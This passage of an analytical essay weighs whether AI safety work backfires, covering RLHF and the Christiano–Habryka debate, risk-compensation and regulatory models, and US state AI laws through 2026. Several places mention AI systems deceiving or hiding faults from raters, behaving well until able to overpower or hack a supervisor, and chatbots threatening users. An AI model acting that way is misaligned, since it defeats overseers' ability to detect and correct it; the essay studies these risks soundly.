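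The founders could have foreseen much of this. They had worked at OpenAI when it first turned to investors, so they knew that the need for money could weaken a lab's safeguards. They could not have known in 2021 how large Anthropic would become, but while it was small they could have published a test of whether the plan was working, such as how much their rivals spent on safety, and said what they would do if the plan failed it. By the time the company was worth enough to change the industry, too many people had a stake in the plan for the company to judge it impartially.

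## Alignment research that also makes AI more capable

Publishing a technical safety method can do harm by making AI more capable, though the risk is less obvious than that of founding an AI company. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI who were worried about the dangers of AI helped to develop it, and it helped to make chatbots good enough to sell.

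RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. The developer has the model write several responses to the same request, and people say which they prefer, which requires them to recognise a good response but not to define one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model by trial and error to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

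In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues used human judgments to train AI to play simple games and control simulated robots. They estimated that 5,000 judgments took about five hours and would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the responses of a model trained this way, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

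People preferred the full-size trained model to the original 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers put examples of good responses in the original model's instructions, so some of the improvement was available without further training. The trained models had also learned from examples written by people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The small trained model was better than the large original at doing what the user had asked, which is what customers pay for, but it didn't know more.

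### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't always judge an action's consequences and a capable system might behave well only until it could seize control. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on human judgments was too expensive to work at all, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would study how to fix them. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of simulating it.

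Christiano argues that researchers learn more from a working system than from reasoning about an imaginary one. More ambitious proposals also need the same parts. In debate, one such proposal, two AI systems argue before a human judge, whose verdicts are used to train them. Christiano also worries that if the safety field avoids anything useful to industry, its members will have no practice at making ideas work.

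Christiano also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth money. In his view, holding it back would also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, so he would rather lose time early than late.

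### How much time did RLHF cost?

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the harm was much greater. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this estimate unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra only 2% to 5%. Christiano still estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 1 to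 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at artificial general intelligence than most AI investment.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused a similar stir. He attributed the stir to ChatGPT being easy to use and to the public not having noticed how far AI had come.

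Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a test in February 2023, when it threatened and insulted some users. Another forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that such a chatbot wasn't fit to sell. Someone else blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The case settles little, since it rests on a guess about Microsoft's training. But it does show why a small difference in average quality could matter a lot commercially, because a company can't sell a chatbot that sometimes behaves appallingly, even if it is usually good.

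They also disagreed about what would have happened without this work. Christiano was sure that others would have developed RLHF. Habryka wanted evidence of a team doing so at a company with no connection to Christiano or his colleagues. He also complained that people defended the work by saying both that it wouldn't have happened without them and that it didn't affect the pace of AI because others would have done it. Christiano's answer is that they did it early, before it was worth much money, so research gained a few years and sales began about when they would have anyway. This is plausible for the 2017 paper but less convincing for the later work, in which his team polished the method until it seemed "production-ready" and some of its members began applying it to products.

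The benefit of starting early was also smaller than Christiano had hoped. He expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on something else until larger models were available, and he considers this the most compelling argument against the work's value.

Still, RLHF didn't have to help safety research much to make up for the lost time. If powerful AI was ten years away, losing 16 weeks removed 3% of the time left to prepare, so RLHF only had to make the remaining safety research about 3% more productive. If powerful AI was four years away, the figure is about 8%. A great deal of later alignment research builds on RLHF, so it probably made up for the lost time even on Habryka's estimate. That calculation leaves out his other main worry, that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race.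 And if the critics are right, nobody can undo the harm, because companies now know that the method works.

Habryka says he had warned for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He recalls Christiano replying that if the effect were so large, more people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. That was weak evidence about a new method, and the team should have properly estimated the size of the effect before making RLHF ready for products.

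### The climber who is bound to fall

Some philosophers think that safety work could be harmful even if it didn't speed up AI at all. In *AI Safety*, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones. Their argument about AI has four premises:

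1. AI will certainly have a safety failure, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't work on AI safety. An invented example shows how much this conclusion depends on the first premise. Suppose AI passes through five stages, and a failure would do 1 unit of harm in the first stage, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the later ones. Development ends with the first failure. The table shows the average harm if AI that survives the first four stages is certain to fail in the fifth, and if it isn't.

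| Chance of failure at each stage | Average harm if AI is bound to fail by stage five | Average harm if AI can get through all five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 15.5 | 0.3 |

If failure is certain, every improvement in safety makes the outcome worse. If failure isn't certain, cutting its chance from 50% to 25% still does harm, but cutting it below about 12% does good. So Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne have a point even without their first premise, because a partial improvement in safety can be worse than none.

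They doubt that safety can improve enough. Every safeguard depends on people who make mistakes, and doing damage is much easier than being precise, just as hitting the wall is easier than hitting the centre of a dartboard. If AI keeps growing more dangerous forever, even a tiny chance of failure at each stage will eventually result in a failure. But if the most dangerous period ends, safety only has to be good enough to get through it.

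A stronger objection is that the argument leaves out every failure after the first. The three philosophers consider the case of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the town becomes the first target, but it is still obviously right. Preventing an early AI failure is similarly right unless that failure would make later ones less likely. The philosophers reply that a small disaster might do that by prompting people to take more care. Yet they also argue, against critics who suggest that we could learn from failures, that people and institutions would probably learn too slowly. If so, there is less reason to let a small disaster happen.

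They also make an exception for safeguards that limit the damage an AI system can do when it fails. These may be worth having even if they let the system become more powerful first, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab if she fell.

### Spending safety on speed

Economists call it *risk compensation* when people respond to added safety by taking more risk. The "dangerous valley", in which safety work makes a risky release profitable, is one example. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though drivers would surely be more careful if a metal spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chest.

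Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, uses a model with a single AI developer to show how strong the effect could be. Let S be the amount of safety work, and C the capability of the system that the developer releases, measured by how much the developer gains if nothing goes wrong. Then

chance of avoiding catastrophe = e^(−C/S)

More capability makes catastrophe more likely, and more safety work makes it less likely. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is the value of a world without the new system. It chooses C to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by C + k. A small increase in C raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer stops when the two are equal, so

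C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k

Each extra unit of safety work therefore leads to an extra unit of capability. The table gives the results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
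| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With little safety work, the developer thinks the system is too dangerous to release, so nobody is at risk. With more safety work, the developer releases a system and keeps making it more capable, and the chance of survival falls towards 37%.

The developer is acting sensibly by its own standards, because its expected value rises from 1 to 1.9 as S rises from 1 to 4. Anyone with the same values should welcome the safety work. But for someone who values the world without the system at 10 instead of 1, the same change lowers the expected value from 10 to 6.1. In this model, safety work backfires only for people who think they have more to lose than the developer does, a group that may well include most of the public.

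The effect disappears once the developer has no reason to add capability. Aircraft are an example. The first ones were so dangerous that hardly anyone flew, so when they became safer, more people flew and more died. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from a more reckless pilot. A legal limit on capability could similarly stop a developer from trading the added safety for more capability.

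A reader of Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI companies weren't holding back for safety reasons, so there was no restraint for safety work to weaken. Trammell thought that was mostly true in 2024 but might well change as AI became more dangerous. By November 2026 it had changed at Anthropic, which had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety could keep up. A safety advance can now directly bring a release forward, so risk compensation is a more serious concern than it was in 2024. To limit it, Trammell suggests improving the safety of systems that companies were going to release anyway, rather than of more powerful ones they are holding back out of fear.

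### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai's argument about obvious and hidden safety problems also concerns the timing of releases. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem *legible* if leaders would delay a release until it was solved, and *illegible* if they overlook it or can't understand it. A chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists illegible ones, including the risk that advanced AI will be bad at philosophy and lead people into catastrophic errors about what matters.

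Suppose the legible problems will take six years to solve and the illegible ones five, and that companies will release powerful AI as soon as the legible ones are solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in four years, companies will release it a year before the illegible ones are solved. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Doing so also changes what to do next, because once leaders understand a problem, solving it removes a reason for them to wait.

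The best reply is that leaders often don't wait for problems to be solved. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems even when problems remain, solving the legible ones just makes those systems safer. Dai answered that the argument then applies only to problems that really do delay a release. That is a reasonable revision, but it makes the argument much narrower. Anyone who uses it against a particular project should be able to say which release the project would bring forward.

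Christiano's defence of RLHF suggests another reply, as Dai acknowledges. Researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as getting today's chatbots to follow instructions, before they can make progress on a less legible one, such as supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Dai would then ask whether there are even less legible problems that they could work on more safely. There may be, but some problems are hard to explain because they aren't important, and researchers who worked only on problems their critics couldn't understand would struggle to notice their own mistakes.

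Another reader complained that RLHF makes hidden problems worse. People reward responses that look good to them, so a model may learn to hide its faults. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or give a model a weak supervisor and have a stronger one check the results. Those options work in an experiment, but they don't help a company's customers if the company skips the check.

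### Reporting the side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that safety researchers measure how much their methods improve capabilities as well as safety. More capable models often do better on safety tests even without work aimed at safety. For example, a model that is better at recognising ordinary pictures also tends to be better at detecting unusual ones, which is useful for safety. A new method should therefore get credit only for the safety improvement beyond what the increase in capability would have brought.

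Suppose each extra point on a capability test usually comes with an extra half point on a safety test. A method that adds 4 points of capability and 3 of safety has a net safety gain of 1, because 2 of the 3 safety points would have come with the extra capability. A method that adds 1.5 points of safety and no capability has a net safety gain of 1.5, so it is better for safety even though it adds half as many safety points.

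Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea to truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence justifies) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They criticise methods such as RLHF because users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences partly trains for intelligence. They also disagree with researchers who say they need to advance capabilities to study future dangers, because plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities and safety researchers can use the results.

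Their proposal takes little work, and it would catch a safety paper that is really a capabilities paper. But it could easily have missed the problem with RLHF, which changed how models used their knowledge more than how much knowledge they contained. An image-recognition score or an exam result doesn't show whether people will pay for a chatbot. These tests also can't detect risk compensation, because a method with no effect on capability can still make a company confident enough to release a more dangerous system. Researchers would also need to estimate how the method will affect what companies sell and when they release it.

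Worrying about side effects has a downside too. One reader of Dai's post argued that the fear of advancing capabilities has probably done more to prevent good safety ideas than to slow AI. Nobody has measured either effect, but before dropping a promising idea, a researcher should at least compare its likely harm with what it could achieve.

### Evaluations and interpretability

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. They don't change the model, so their effect differs from that of RLHF. Trammell suggests using them to show developers that a system is riskier than they think, which should make the developers more careful. Evaluations can also bring developers' estimates of the risk closer together, so that the most optimistic developer is less likely to go ahead alone.

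But good results can give a company the confidence to release a model. By Dai's argument, a test that exposes an unnoticed problem gives leaders a reason to wait, while a safeguard that gets a model through a familiar test leaves them with one less. One reader said the post had made them care slightly less about preventing people from using AI to build biological and similar weapons. That would be a mistake if companies will release the models anyway, because the safeguards could then prevent real attacks.

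Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, can also improve both safety and capability. If researchers find out why a model deceives people, they may be able to stop the deception, and if they find out why it makes mistakes in arithmetic, they can make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal is most useful here, because researchers can test a model before and after they apply what they have learned.

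Experiments that deliberately create dangerous behaviour on a small scale are harder to judge. Christiano wants more of them, such as training a weak AI system that behaves well until it can overpower an equally weak supervisor. One reader imagined a case in which the system learns to hack its supervisor, but stops once the supervisor punishes it for getting close. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also reward the system for exploring. It then behaves well for a long time before hacking the supervisor, but the researchers have shown everyone that rewarding exploration makes AI more capable. Christiano thinks researchers can usually avoid this by giving a weak system the motive to rebel without any new abilities. Such an experiment would be of little use to a company that only wants a better product.

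## AI safety laws, from California's SB 1047 to federal preemption

Lawmakers can't test a law the way a researcher can test a risky experiment, by running it on a weak AI system first. Even a bill that fails can change what its opponents do. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, the first major American bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models responsible for preventing disasters. The governor vetoed it. Since then three states have passed weaker laws, AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on elections, and politicians in Washington have repeatedly tried to override the states. Critics of SB 1047 think it provoked this opposition, while its supporters think it made the later laws possible.

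### What SB 1047 required

The final version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Wiener called these requirements light-touch because the largest companies had already promised to test for such dangers.

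OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. They argued that a developer can't control what others do with a model it has given away, that start-ups would leave the state, and that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

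Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts to propose something better. One of them was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

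### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The experts recommended that the state make companies disclose more about their safety practices, report accidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version could still have blocked a dangerous release, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53.

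| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the law block a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Safety plan | Required | Required and public | Required and public |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

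SB 1047 clearly helped bring about SB 53. The two bills have the same author and the same computing threshold, and the veto of SB 1047 led to the expert advice that shaped SB 53. SB 53 also looked moderate compared with SB 1047, which made it easier for a governor to sign and for companies to accept.

It is less clear that California needed the fight over SB 1047. By 2025 the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks, and the European Union was about to require something similar. A modest disclosure bill might have passed in 2024 if Wiener had started with one. SB 53 also led to a weaker law in New York, because Hochul could insist on following California's model. SB 1047 probably got California a disclosure law sooner than it otherwise would have, but nobody knows whether a smaller bill would have done the same with less trouble.

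### Spending against the laws' authors

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started with about $100 million and supports light regulation under one set of national rules, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

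The biggest contest was over Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher. The industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

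The RAISE Act clearly made Bores a target, but it is more doubtful that the state bills led to the network's creation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the network as one of several modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake's strategy was to raise an enormous sum, reward allies in both parties and punish opponents. AI investors had seen this strategy used and could well have copied it without SB 1047. Andreessen's hostility also predated the bill. In a manifesto of October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced it, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

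The money achieved little in the general election. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost, and by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But state legislators have seen that an AI safety bill can draw $8 million in opposition spending, and there is no way to count the bills they then decided not to write.

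### Attempts to override the states

*Preemption* means that federal law replaces state law on a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. At least one Republican who voted for the bill later said she hadn't known about the ban. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language by November.

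President Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws, and EPIC replied that the agency has no such power either.

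States mostly kept regulating AI after Trump's order. Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act days later, and by June 2026 states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado is the main exception. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over its 2024 AI law, and the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already delayed the original law, and its governor had doubts about it when he signed it.

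There is little evidence that SB 1047 caused the push for preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the bills had nothing to do with catastrophes. Companies facing that many bills, on subjects from hiring to deepfakes, would have wanted a single national rule anyway. The group also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra taxes as businesses adopt AI faster. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions, and even if it is right, it is weak evidence about the effects of laws such as SB 53 that cover a handful of companies.

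### The House draft

On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that outside auditors would have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. SB 1047 had included audits, but SB 53, the California law the draft would have replaced, did not, so the federal draft was stricter on this point.

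The draft also copied SB 53, or drew on the same sources. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue and defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 has the same phrase and the same three figures. The draft's maximum fine was higher than SB 53's, at $1 million a day. The shared wording is better evidence of SB 1047's influence than the preemption fight, because lawmakers could have wanted a national rule regardless of California, but they are unlikely to have chosen identical wording by chance.

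Safety groups objected to the freeze. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which still barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a version that would preserve stricter state laws, so California could demand more than Congress does but not less. The timing suggests that the elections mattered, though House Democrats had already rejected the June draft within hours of its release.

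### The White House Accord

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September 2026 there was almost no chance that Congress would act before the elections. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on what he called "Super Intelligence". It includes internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The agreement is not legally binding, although the White House was considering making it so, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

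Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all fought SB 1047 in 2024, signed and so accepted outside audits two years later. The state laws are unlikely to be the main reason they signed. Trump had already ordered voluntary government reviews of new models in June, and recent cyberattacks by AI systems and public warnings from AI researchers had alarmed Congress. A voluntary deal is also much less of a burden on a company than a law, because the company can leave if its competitors do.

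### Where matters stand after the elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but they would need two thirds of each chamber to override a Trump veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favour light rules that both sides can accept. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

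So far the opposition has not left safety laws weaker than they were before SB 1047, when there were none of this kind. That doesn't prove SB 1047 was a good bet, since the ten-year ban came fairly close to passing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law like SB 53 does 10 units of good and the ban would have done 60 units of harm. If SB 1047 raised the chance of the law by 50 percentage points, its expected benefit was 5 units. Its expected harm was greater than that only if it also raised the chance of the ban by more than about 8 points. Given the thousand other state bills and the example of Fairshake, an increase that large seems unlikely. The second reading is therefore the stronger one, though SB 1047 probably led the industry to organise sooner and gave it an obvious first set of opponents.

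Wiener could have known in 2024 that the companies would fight, because they said they would. He had less reason to expect a national campaign against all state AI laws.

### How a weak safety rule can make AI less safe

A law can also backfire without provoking anyone, if it puts its duties on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies. A *generalist* builds a general-purpose AI model, and a *specialist* adapts it for a particular use, such as a hospital. They move in this order:

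1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The generalist decides how much to invest in performance and safety.
3. The specialist adds its own investment and sells the product.
4. They share the revenue. If either company pulls out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, the companies split the revenue equally and safety doesn't affect the cost of performance, so we can look at safety alone. Let *g* be the generalist's safety work and *d* the specialist's, so that the product's safety is g + d. Customers pay 1 for each unit of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of its own work:

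generalist's profit from safety = ½(g + d) − g²

specialist's profit from safety = ½(g + d) − d²

Without regulation, each company works until one more unit of work would cost more than the half unit of revenue it brings in. Each stops at ¼, so the product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4, a level it already exceeds. The generalist can now do no safety work, knowing that the specialist must still meet the minimum. The generalist's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.20, because it saves more on costs than it loses in revenue. The specialist does only what the law requires, so safety falls to 0.4. The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to several rules.

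| Rule | Generalist's work | Specialist's work | Product's safety | Generalist's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Generalist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

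(The specialist accepts a loss on safety in the third row because it still makes money from the product's performance.)

In this example, a rule on the specialist alone backfires if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing. A higher one improves safety but leaves the specialist worse off, until the rule is so strict that the specialist would rather give up. The same minimum of 0.4 raises safety if it applies to the generalist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs take this squared form and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule. In their simulations, letting the companies renegotiate how they share the revenue didn't prevent the rule from backfiring.

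Their second finding, in the last row, is that suitable rules on both companies make the product safer and both companies richer. Each company would like the other to do more safety work, but without a law neither can trust the other's promise to do it, because each does better by cutting back. The law makes both promises credible. So a company that opposes regulation isn't always protecting its profits, and some companies should welcome rules that also bind their partners.

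The model leaves out competition between generalists, although competition between developers is a major worry in AI. It also assumes that customers pay for safety, that the regulator can measure it, and that a specialist never undoes the generalist's safety work. If customers pay nothing for protection against a catastrophe, the companies do no safety work to begin with, so a weak rule cannot reduce it.

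Still, it is a useful test of the American proposals. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all place their duties on the generalist, so they avoid this kind of backfiring. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI points towards rules on specialists, which are riskier if they are weak and the generalist has none. Preemption could unintentionally leave laws that fall mainly on specialists if Congress froze state laws on developing AI, let states regulate its use and passed no rules of its own for developers. The June draft avoided this by including federal duties for developers, but a later compromise that kept the freeze and dropped the audits would not avoid it.

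### Who can undo a law

The measures from SB 1047 to the Accord include most of the ways a government can act on AI, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

| Measure | Who can undo it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Any company that signed | An announcement |
| Executive order | The president | A signature |
| State law | The state, or Congress by preemption | A new law |
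| Federal law | Congress and the president | Usually 60 of 100 senators, a House majority and a signature |
| Court ruling on what a law means | A higher court or the legislature | An appeal or a new law |
| Court ruling on the Constitution | A higher court, or an amendment | Often decades |

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The next president can revoke Trump's order against state AI laws just as quickly. But revoking it won't restore Colorado's old law, so a measure that is easy to reverse can still have effects that outlast it.

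A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The one in the June draft would have ended the freeze on state laws after three years. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, supporters of state laws would need 60 senators to end a freeze that had no sunset, whereas the industry would usually need 60 to extend one that did. A sunset is therefore a large improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the freeze would end. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Sunsets also endanger laws that work. Political objections to a federal agency have helped delay the long-term renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

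Fixed thresholds go out of date faster than the laws that contain them. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10^26 operations with a twenty-seventh as many, and a law with the old threshold would not cover the new model. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027. SB 53 only requires a state department to recommend changes to the legislature each year. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but a later governor who dislikes the law could have the agency raise the threshold until no company qualifies, so Karnofsky's objection to option value in politics applies here too.

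### A lawsuit that could set a precedent

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

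The non-profits' suit could win a court order that does what no legislature has attempted, but a loss could do harm beyond the legal fees. If an appeals court rules that building dangerous AI isn't an unfair business practice, lower courts will have to follow the ruling, and companies will cite it against narrower claims that might have succeeded. Suppose the non-profits have a 2% chance of winning and a 30% chance of a defeat that sets such a precedent. For someone who wants a halt, the suit is then worth a try, legal fees aside, only if the precedent would do less than a fifteenth as much harm as a win would do good.

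Several things limit the damage. A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The judge might also dismiss the case without deciding anything about AI, because the non-profits haven't lost money or property, as California's unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs. California's legislature could change the law if an appeals court read it narrowly. Even an unsuccessful suit can be useful, as when Musk's case against OpenAI made the founders' emails public.

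The non-profits can also limit the risk somewhat by choosing not to appeal if they lose at trial. But if they win, the companies would certainly appeal against an order to stop, and a higher court could overturn it. That ruling would bind every later case, including those brought by other groups that want to sue AI companies. Any one organisation can bring a case like the non-profits' without asking those groups.

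## Public warnings, from the 2023 pause letter to the Coxon resignation

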